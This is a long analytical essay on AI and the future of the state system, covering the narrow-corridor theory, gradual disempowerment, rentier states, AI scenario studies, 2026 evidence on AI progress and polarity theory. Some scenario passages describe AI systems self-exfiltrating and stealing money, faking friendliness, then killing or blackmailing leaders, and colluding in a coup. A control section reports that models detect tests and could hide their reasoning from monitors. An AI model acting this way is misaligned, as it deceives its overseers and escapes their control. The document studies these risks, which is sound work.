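The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe both dangers in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to protect people from one another, and a "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to dominate them. They argue that people are free only in the narrow corridor between the two, where a capable state faces a society organised well enough to restrain it. In an interview with the British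 magazine Prospect, Robinson cited China as a despotic Leviathan and Yemen and Lebanon as absent ones.

Staying in the corridor takes constant effort. As the state does more, citizens organise to control it, and their demands make the state do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says liberty comes from people mobilising to defend it, not from clever constitutional design.

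*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) formalizes the idea. In its model, a ruling elite invests in state capacity, such as the ability to collect taxes, while society invests in its ability to act together. The two sides then compete for power, and the winner sets policy. Each side's capacity is hard to build at first but gets easier to build past a threshold. If the elite starts far ahead, it comes to dominate society and the state becomes despotic. If society starts far ahead, the state stays weak. If they start roughly level, each keeps investing to match the other and both become strong.

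In the model, despotic states are less capable in the long run than states in the corridor, because an elite without a rival has little reason to keep building the state's capacity. A shock that strengthens the state can bring a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it into despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that war does not always build states in the way Tilly's phrase suggests. By the same logic, an AI that made every government stronger might improve life in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but endanger freedom in Britain.

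*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used large language models to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. The scores placed Britain and the United States inside the corridor, showed China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 moving into state dominance, and kept the Congo near the bottom on both measures. They largely agree with the book's classification, but this is weak confirmation because the models' training data probably included material about the book.

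### How AI could push a state out of the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to AGI. They expect it to change what individual officials decide, how government agencies are organised, and how citizens tell a government what they want. Any of these changes could make a government despotic.

Many laws are bearable only because officials overlook trivial offences. In 2022 Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. AI that watched every street camera could hold people to the same standard all the time. Inside an agency, AGI could replace most of the officials who now use their judgement. Bullock and colleagues expect that very few people would then make the decisions, unless someone deliberately spreads control of the system. Citizens might also let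 "digital twins", AI models of their own preferences, vote or comment on policy for them, and anyone able to manipulate the twins could fake public consent.

Even crude automation can do a lot of damage. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated comparison of income records to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Australians could still hold the state to account by suing, but it took four years.

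A state starts to become an absent Leviathan, one too weak to govern, if AGI spreads to citizens, companies and criminals faster than to governments. A state can regulate only what it can measure, and AI could help people invent false identities or build financial structures too complicated for officials to follow. Honest use could also overwhelm an agency if billions of AI agents acted for their users at once. Organisations made up largely of AI agents might coordinate people better than the state does, which would weaken the state's legitimacy. Armed groups could use AI to plan insurgencies. The result would closely resemble RAND's Wild Frontier scenario.

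Bullock and colleagues do not say which danger is more likely. Much depends on whether the government or everyone else adopts AI faster, which will differ by country.

### Weak and overpowering states side by side

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expects both outcomes at once. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, is about AI and synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. According to PoliticsHome's summary of the book, *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, Suleyman predicts that the cost of power will fall faster than ever before, which "threatens the foundations of the nation state itself". Everyone, including people who want to do harm, would have abilities that only governments and billionaires have now.

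The book foresees some countries breaking up into a patchwork of small, overlapping authorities, much like Bull's new medievalism. In others, rulers would use AI, cameras and robots to control their people more completely than any twentieth-century dictator could. A public that had lived through an engineered epidemic might well accept such extreme surveillance for fear of another. Suleyman and Ian Bremmer also wrote in *The AI power paradox* that AI threatens states' position as the world's main geopolitical actors.

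Suleyman's remedy is a stronger state. Gardels notes in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, as Suleyman recognises, that the technology erodes the authority of any government that tries to contain it. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), two reviewers with the US Army, object to the remedy itself. They argue in their review, *The Coming Wave*, that no single state can contain a technology that almost anyone could use, so states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate on containing it.

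A forecast that some states will weaken and others will grow stronger is hard to refute unless it identifies which ones. Part of the answer comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the outcome depends on how strong the state and society are at the start. The answer also depends on where the government gets its money.

### Governments without taxpayers or soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. This need has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. AI could remove it even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none tries to seize power.

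Workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for more than a century, and most governments rely heavily on taxing what their citizens earn and spend. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would lose little revenue by neglecting its people's health and education.

A government also needs soldiers and police who will obey it. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon failed. Automated forces might never refuse such an order, and AI surveillance could detect a protest before it began. People in courts and ministries soften the law by using their judgement when they apply it. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

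Governments would have strong reasons to make these changes anyway. AI officials would be cheaper and faster, and would not take bribes or build followings of their own. A country that kept people in these jobs might also fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people are safe and perhaps rich, and they still vote, but their votes no longer much affect what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats its people as a nuisance or a threat, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms. Sharing out the profits of AI would relieve poverty, but it would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

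Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But they live among a working majority that the state does need and that expects to retire one day. Their influence shows that voting gives people some power even when the state doesn't need their work, though it doesn't show how long people would keep the vote if the state needed almost nobody.

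*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI will need human engineers, electricians and builders for some time, and a government that let its society fall apart might lose them. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme but unlikely case in which AGI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and causes human productivity to collapse. If that happened before machines could maintain themselves, the government would probably become weak rather than all-powerful.

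### The evidence from oil states

Countries whose governments get most of their income from oil are the nearest existing test of how states behave when they depend less on their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income resembles rent from a property more than a tax on work. The theory is that a ruler who doesn't tax people has less need to bargain with them, and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Many studies have found that countries with more oil are less democratic.

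Such comparisons may mislead. Bad government may cause dependence on oil, because a country with weak institutions may fail to develop other industries. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) cites research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte that supports this explanation. Oil countries may also differ from others in their history or culture, which could explain both their economies and their politics.

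Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. If oil causes autocracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as it comes to depend on oil, but Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern.

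Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil had changed during those two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry while prices rose sharply, and the money went to rulers. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that from about 1980, autocracies with more oil were less likely to become democracies.

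The reply is convincing about timing, since oil can't free a ruler from depending on taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the proceeds. But it supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Oil seems to help existing autocracies survive, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

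The Gulf monarchies complicate the theory further. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. The rulers hardly need their citizens' taxes or labour, yet they give citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs. The economy depends on the foreign workers, but they are treated far worse because employers can replace any one of them and the state can deport them. Being useful therefore doesn't protect people unless they are also hard to replace or able to cause trouble, and AI could make both less likely.

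Oil states don't show what happens when a ruler can do without human soldiers, police and clerks. Their rulers still need these workers, even if they hire some of them abroad.

Andersen and Ross's point about who gets the money also matters for AI. If AI replaces well-paid workers, every government will lose tax revenue from wages. A government that can tax the AI companies may become richer and less dependent on its citizens. A country whose accountants and programmers lose their jobs to foreign AI may be unable to tax the profits, leaving it with more people to support and less money. The same technology could therefore push the United States or China towards despotism and a poorer country towards failure, the mixture that Suleyman expects.

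### AI as an aid to administration

Governments were under strain before AGI. *State*, a chapter in ODNI's 2021 Global Trends report, describes a growing gap between what people demand and what governments can deliver. AI could narrow that gap, and Bullock and colleagues themselves make much of the argument that it could.

Their best example is American tax enforcement. The tax authority audits many poor families who claim a credit for low earners, partly because basic software can check their simple returns but not the complicated returns of wealthy people. A more capable AI could also check the complicated returns and ignore small mistakes in the simple ones, so the state would collect more money and treat people more fairly. AI could also do the work of a policy analyst, with one agent reading the regulations and another the case law, while an official approved or rejected the result.

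It is less clear how far governments have adopted AI. Bullock and colleagues examined an official list of more than 1,000 uses of AI that the US federal government began compiling in 2023. Most produced or simplified data or supported human decisions, and none were AI agents that completed varied, complex tasks alone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their uses of AI, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Bullock wrote in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that Elon Musk was pushing in 2025 to speed up adoption. Bullock warned that moving too slowly would let criminals outpace the government and that moving too fast would invite surveillance.

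Albania appeared to go furthest in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, though Rama remained legally responsible for it. AI agents can now do much more than they could when Bullock and colleagues wrote, but the number of AI uses and Diella's title don't show how much authority officials have handed over.

Officials can also fail to act on what an AI tool finds. In one field test in India, an AI model identified companies that existed only on paper to evade tax. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so. Delays like this would hold back a would-be despot as well as a reformer, but they would matter much less if AI also handled the follow-up.

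### Whether the state system would survive

A despotic state is still a sovereign state by Spruyt's definition. Despotic, weak and free states have existed side by side for centuries, and Acemoglu does not regard despotic or weak states as temporary. If AI turned every democracy into a dictatorship, it would be a disaster for their citizens, but the system of sovereign states would remain.

A despotic state could still end the state system by conquering the others. In the fourth century BC, the reformer Shang Yang helped to make Qin unusually powerful, and Qin eventually conquered the other Chinese states. Acemoglu and Robinson find that free states become more capable in the long run, which is some comfort, but Qin needed only to be stronger than its neighbours at the right time. That finding might also not hold with AI, because it depends on a society that can keep up with the state.

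In recent decades, outsiders have more often meddled in failed states or tried to rebuild them than conquered them. The American Interest (2017) calls peace talks, training missions and elections futile in places such as Somalia, South Sudan and Libya, yet all three states still exist. In early 2025 the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, captured the two largest cities in the eastern Congo, but other governments continued to treat both cities as Congolese. Rich states with few defenders are also at risk of conquest. Iraq annexed oil-rich Kuwait in 1990, and an international coalition drove it out within seven months.

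This restraint depends on having enough working states to enforce it. If dozens of governments failed at once, some of the remaining states might take territory, which would probably leave fewer and larger states. Under the corridor model, nearly all states are unlikely to fail together, because a common shock affects strong and weak states differently. But the model does not include a technology that lets small groups kill millions, which could overwhelm strong states as well.

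Gradual disempowerment could end human government while leaving national borders intact. A country remains an ordinary state, however badly it treats its people, as long as its ministers can overrule the AI systems that run its army and tax offices. If nobody can overrule those systems, force and authority have passed to machines, even if countries still have presidents and compete with one another as before.

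Kulveit and colleagues also see competition between states as one of the main causes of this outcome. A country that required human officials and soldiers would give up some of AI's benefits and could end up weaker than countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think these requirements would work only if many countries adopted them together.

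## What the scenario studies assume and what evidence bears on it in 2026

The seven cases end in very different worlds, from a single ruler over all countries to many governments too weak to govern. Most of the difference comes from six assumptions: how fast the technology improves, how much it costs others to copy it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how easily its owner can turn it into wealth or force, whether people stay in control of it, and whether governments respond in time. Hardly any of the studies state all six, so several entries in the table are inferences from the argument.

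States in general lose power in only two of RAND's eight futures. Those two rest on opposite assumptions about copying, so each has its own row in the table.

| Case | Who gains power | Polarity | Speed | Copying | Attack or defence | Turning it into power | Control | States' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forecast (Herz, Russell) | A world authority, or nobody | No separate great powers | Already fast enough | Costly, governments only | Attack wins outright | Immediate | People keep it | Unite or perish |
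| Technopolar world (Bremmer, 2021) | Technology companies | Companies beside or above states | Steady, no AGI needed | Costly, so few firms lead | Not central | Easy, through platforms and cloud services | Companies keep it | Too slow |
| Nonstate World (2012) | Companies, charities, cities, rich individuals | Multipolar, with states less central | Steady | Cheap | Small groups gain | Through networks | People keep it, widely spread | Fails on shared problems |
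| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and groups | Fragmented | Fast | Cheap | Attack favoured | Quick, even for small groups | Patchy | Too late |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems | A coalition of AIs dominates | Fast | Costly, few developers | AI can defeat governments | People hand over vital tasks | Lost | Too late |
| Singleton | One state, company or AI | Unipolar, then a single authority | Very fast | Too slow, or the leader blocks it | Leader can disarm rivals | Quick | Leader keeps it, or loses it | Too late |
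| Standoff by sabotage | Neither of two great powers | Bipolar | Slow enough to detect | Rival stays close | Sabotage beats protection | Decisive for a sole owner | In doubt, which frightens both | In time |
| Weak or despotic states | Rulers, AI owners, armed groups or AIs | Any | Gradual is enough | Cheap copies weaken states | Matters most in weak states | By replacing workers, soldiers and officials | Can fade even if AIs obey | Competition discourages it |

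The rows differ most on copying. The Wild Frontier requires AGI to be cheap to copy, whereas a singleton is possible only if nobody can copy the leader's AI in time. News that powerful models are spreading is therefore evidence for the Wild Frontier and against a singleton, and anyone who counts it simply as evidence of collapse will overestimate the danger.

Nearly all the scenarios in the table in which states lose their place also depend on governments acting too late. The nuclear forecast is an exception, because the response its supporters wanted, a world government, would itself have ended the state system.

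### Changing one assumption at a time

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios, each of which branches into two endings. The web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, distinguishes the scenarios by whether AI-automated research speeds up progress or leaves it gradual, and by whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete.

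In "The Plateau", AI progress has nearly stopped when the leading company stakes everything on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary, useful technology. If it works, a rival matches the result within four months and publishes a model that anyone can download. A research group then removes the model's safeguards, and cyberattacks overwhelm small companies and town governments. States still gain authority in this second ending. The EU gets a cyber police force, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of very large models.

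In "Big AI", three American companies hold about 85 per cent of the market for advanced AI. One of the scenario's two endings is mostly about lost jobs. In the other, "Silicon Blackmail", the companies threaten to leave Europe over a data protection law, and the EU weakens the law. The technology is much the same in both, and the outcome depends on whether the companies use their leverage and whether governments act together. This is a milder version of Bremmer's 2021 thesis. Washington's export order of June 2026 is evidence against this view where the government can give the company orders, but much less so elsewhere.

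"Diplomacy" has the most clearly distinct endings, and a technical discovery determines whether diplomacy works. In both, an AI model copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and the shock brings governments together. In one ending, researchers learn to detect when a model is deceiving them, and dozens of countries sign a treaty to license and inspect the strongest systems. In the other, a new design stops models from writing out their reasoning in readable language, so researchers can no longer check them properly. Trust fades, and by 2031 the United States and China are racing again.

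"Arms Race" splits into two branches, depending on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it. An invasion leads to a war between the superpowers, while a blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then a wary balance among three blocs.

"Take-off" is the most instructive of the five for the state system. By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations and people mostly approve their recommendations. If the systems are broadly friendly, the economy booms and a de facto world government emerges. If they were only pretending to be, they kill or blackmail leaders, build a joint successor, and confine people to comfortable enclaves. The endings differ enormously for people, but the state system loses its authority in both, as it does in *AI 2027*.

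Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, vary their assumptions more systematically in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

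| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | World One: an arms race that could give the winner a lasting advantage | World Two: the United States stands alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | World Three: superintelligence spreads to many actors | World Four: a brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | World Five: a long innovation race | World Six: a comfortable American lead |
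| Limited AI, easy to copy | World Seven: a contest to spread systems abroad | World Eight: an ordinary technology, with a contest like the one over 5G |

World One and World Three differ only in how easy copying is, yet the first could produce a singleton and the third resembles The Wild Frontier. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls a government could enforce. In World Three, they would put more effort into defences against cyber and biological attack, because controls would at best delay copying. They advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, then check how badly each policy would fail in the others.

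Their framework is for American officials, and every world in it has a government in Washington that can carry out a plan. It treats loss of control as a danger to manage within some of the worlds, not as one of the axes that define them, although they suggest that a later version might separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Judging by "Take-off", whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous would matter more to most people than whether China is racing.

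*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. The uncertainties include capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The scenarios "do not account for any policy intervention" because officials are meant to test policies against them. A bad ending in such a study therefore describes what might happen if governments did nothing new.

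### The speed of progress

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI's geopolitical effects depend on how the technology develops. Many leaders of AI companies think performance will keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

The most striking new data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), even though competitors can now see where OpenAI stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about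 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

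The acceleration may be a one-off. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. This explanation fits a comment by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

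Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149, though the two models had about the same loss. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when almost all its progress came from later stages of training. Loss therefore missed much of the progress in that period, and a steep fall in loss now could make progress look greater than it is.

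Broader measures give more mixed results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of models that reason step by step. The fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. If AI advances were already speeding up further AI research, one would expect each company to keep accelerating.

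In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This only partly conflicts with the October report, because The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the method as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is well short of AI doing the work alone.

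Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but it also states that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable. Research has not necessarily grown as much as code output. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates from Anthropic's figures that coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. "Take-off", by Özcan and colleagues, imagines something similar for mid-2026, with AI doubling the pace of algorithmic research but a shortage of computing power limiting the overall gain to 1.5 times.

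Progress is clearly fast, and "The Plateau", in which capabilities have levelled off by late 2026, looks wrong. It is still unclear whether progress has begun to sustain itself. OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly during 2027 if the company was using up a backlog, but should keep falling at the new rate or faster if AI is driving the improvement.

### How easily others can copy it

Copying looks fairly easy for now, since the AI Futures Project estimated in August that the best Chinese models were only about four months behind. China also produces the best models that anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), published by The Record, describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work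 well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

A four-month lag matters more when progress is faster. At OpenAI's old rate, loss fell by less than 0.01 in four months, but at the new rate it falls by about 0.05, which used to take more than two years. Faster progress could therefore leave rivals much further behind even if they copied just as quickly as before.

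Sullivan and Feldman add that a model may be much easier to copy than the chips, data centres and skilled people behind it. This weakens the case for The Wild Frontier, but the danger would remain if one copy were enough to do serious harm. Free access to strong models also depends on a few companies in China and on their government. In "Arms Race", China's companies stop publishing their models in late 2026. They had not stopped by the time of the House report, but the Chinese government could make them.

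### Software flaws and repairs

Public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled.

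Large companies seem able to keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent of these flaws had a recorded fix, although some of the reports may have been recent.

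If repair depends on money and staff, AI-assisted attacks will hurt poor states more than rich ones. That would widen the gap between states instead of weakening all of them, which is closer to Suleyman's mixture of failing and overpowering states than to The Wild Frontier. But software is a poor guide to biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

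### Institutions as the limit on speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people and organisations, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. METR found a small example of this gap in March 2026. About half of the AI agents' code changes that passed a standard set of tests would still not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Newer agents may well do better.

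In "Take-off", by contrast, companies adopt AI faster than any earlier technology because agents use the same software as the people they work with. The disagreement is largely about whether AI has to fit into existing organisations. A ministry may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new company that AI runs from the start has nothing to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case for governments and armies, which matter most for the state system and which start-ups cannot simply replace.

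Because institutions are slow, a government that reached AGI first would need longer to turn it into military or economic dominance, but the governments trying to restrain it would also be slow. Kapoor and colleagues call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Control and the response so far

Checking whether an AI system is under control is getting harder. In November 2026, researchers writing for METR examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In another METR experiment, a little training enabled four models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning 8.8 per cent of the time on average, up from 2.9 per cent.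 That rate is still low, but a model with much better control over its written reasoning could hide a plan from the people reading it. In the worse ending of "Diplomacy", researchers lose the ability to read models' reasoning.

Both results weaken the assumption that developers would notice a problem early, which several of the more hopeful scenarios depend on. Neither result comes close to the collusion between AI systems in The AGI Coup.

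Some of the response has come from companies. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that companies held to a limit on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is harder to make safe. Any such limits would be voluntary unless governments enforced them.

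Governments have acted quickly on individual models, as Washington did in June 2026, but they have not limited how powerful AI may become. In "Diplomacy", an AI's crypto thefts lead to an international summit within months. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similar warning in the real world. Two months later, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, though the two events may be unrelated.

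### Assumptions that remain untested or fixed

Several assumptions cannot be tested yet. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, whether a developer could keep its methods secret once AI did all the research, or whether a government would dare to switch off a model its country depended on.

The scenario studies could vary other assumptions but rarely do. RAND's grid, the Centre for Future Generations' two variables and Sullivan and Feldman's three questions all omit the balance between attack and defence, although The Wild Frontier depends on it. They also omit how easily AI can be turned into power, and GO-Science's uncertainty about adoption is the closest equivalent.

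None of the four studies treats people's loyalty to the state as a separate variable. That loyalty helped states survive despite Herz's forecast, and a government that lost control of AI might still keep its people's loyalty, especially if the alternative was a company or a machine that nobody had chosen.

The assumptions also tend to be correlated, which a grid with separate axes doesn't show. Fast progress makes a short lag matter more, leaves governments less time to act, and probably makes models harder to check. Slow progress has the opposite effects. A future in which AI improves very fast but governments have ample time to respond is probably one of the least likely, though the grid gives it as much space as any other.

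## Whether one, two or many great powers make a more stable system

Scenario studies also make assumptions about polarity, usually without stating them. RAND counts its scenario with one dominant power, The New '90s, as a good outcome and its scenario with two, Cold War 2, as a bad one. The sabotage standoff works best when each side has only one main rival to watch. Scholars have disagreed about such assumptions since the 1960s, partly because they mean different things by "stable".

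### Many powers or two

Deutsch and Singer made the classic case for many powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They started from the number of pairwise relationships in a system, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n powers. Two powers form one pair, and five form ten. Among five powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on another, and powers outside a quarrel can mediate, whereas with only two, every quarrel is with the same enemy.

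Governments also have limited attention. A state can give a single rival all of it, but four rivals get only a quarter each on average. Deutsch and Singer suggested that two states drift towards armed conflict only if they give each other some minimum share of their attention. If that minimum were 30 per cent, five powers that divided their attention evenly would give each other 25 per cent, too little for any pair to drift towards conflict. Arms races would also slow down. Lewis Richardson, a pioneer in the mathematics of war, had described races in which each side's spending drives up the other's. When a state has four rivals, each rival has less reason to assume that the state's new weapons are meant for it.

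Counting pairs can also support the opposite conclusion, because more pairs mean more opportunities for war. If every pair had a 1 per cent chance of going to war each year, the chance of at least one war would be 1 per cent with two powers and nearly 10 per cent with five. For five powers to be safer than two, the danger within each pair would have to fall by about nine tenths, but attention per rival falls by only three quarters. The argument therefore depends heavily on the minimum. It also assumes that states divide their attention fairly evenly, and they often don't. Before 1914, France and Germany watched each other far more closely than either watched Japan.

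Kenneth Waltz argued, also in 1964 and again in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*, that two great powers make a more stable system. His first point was that each of the two knows where the danger comes from and can't hope that somebody else will deal with it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped for that at times in the 1930s.

His second point was that a superpower depends on its own weapons more than on its allies, so it is freer to restrain them. The United States did this in 1956, when it pressed Britain and France to withdraw from the Suez Canal. In 1914, by contrast, Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, its one dependable ally among the great powers, so it backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the dispute drew in most of Europe.

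Waltz also thought that miscalculation was more likely among many powers. Waltz (2000) later wrote that with more than two powers, governments are less certain of one another's strength and must also judge whether coalitions will hold together. Deutsch and Singer expected the same complexity to dilute hostility. Both effects are plausible, and it is impossible to tell by logic alone which is larger.

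### One dominant power

Neither side of this debate said much about a system with a single great power. After the Soviet Union dissolved, many realists expected such a system to be short-lived, because other states would ally against the United States or grow strong enough to challenge it.

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that the system led by the United States was peaceful and durable. No state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so there would be no struggle over who led the system. Other states had less reason to fight each other, because they knew which side would win if the United States intervened. Opposing the United States was so expensive that most governments would prefer to side with it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this system was that Americans would lose interest in the rest of the world.

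Wohlforth predicted that it would be many decades before any state could match the United States in any of the main elements of power, but China's economy overtook the American one at purchasing power parity less than twenty years later. The American military lead has lasted better. Scholars now disagree about how many great powers there are. Motin (2024) counts the United States, China and Russia, while Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks maintained in 2023 that there was still only one. A reply to them in the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) argued that China can influence major decisions with enough technology of adequate quality, even if it isn't the best.

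In *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12), Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. But he pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. That period was less than a tenth of the country's history but accounted for more than a quarter of its time at war. He compared it with earlier periods by counting "great-power years", one for each year that each great power existed.

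| | Several powers, 1816–1945 | Two powers, 1946–1989 | One power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

Monteiro argues that during the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn to the other for protection. When there is only one great power, a small state that quarrels with it has no such protector, so it may try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The dominant power may attack before the small state succeeds. If the dominant power instead withdraws from a region, the states there may fight one another.

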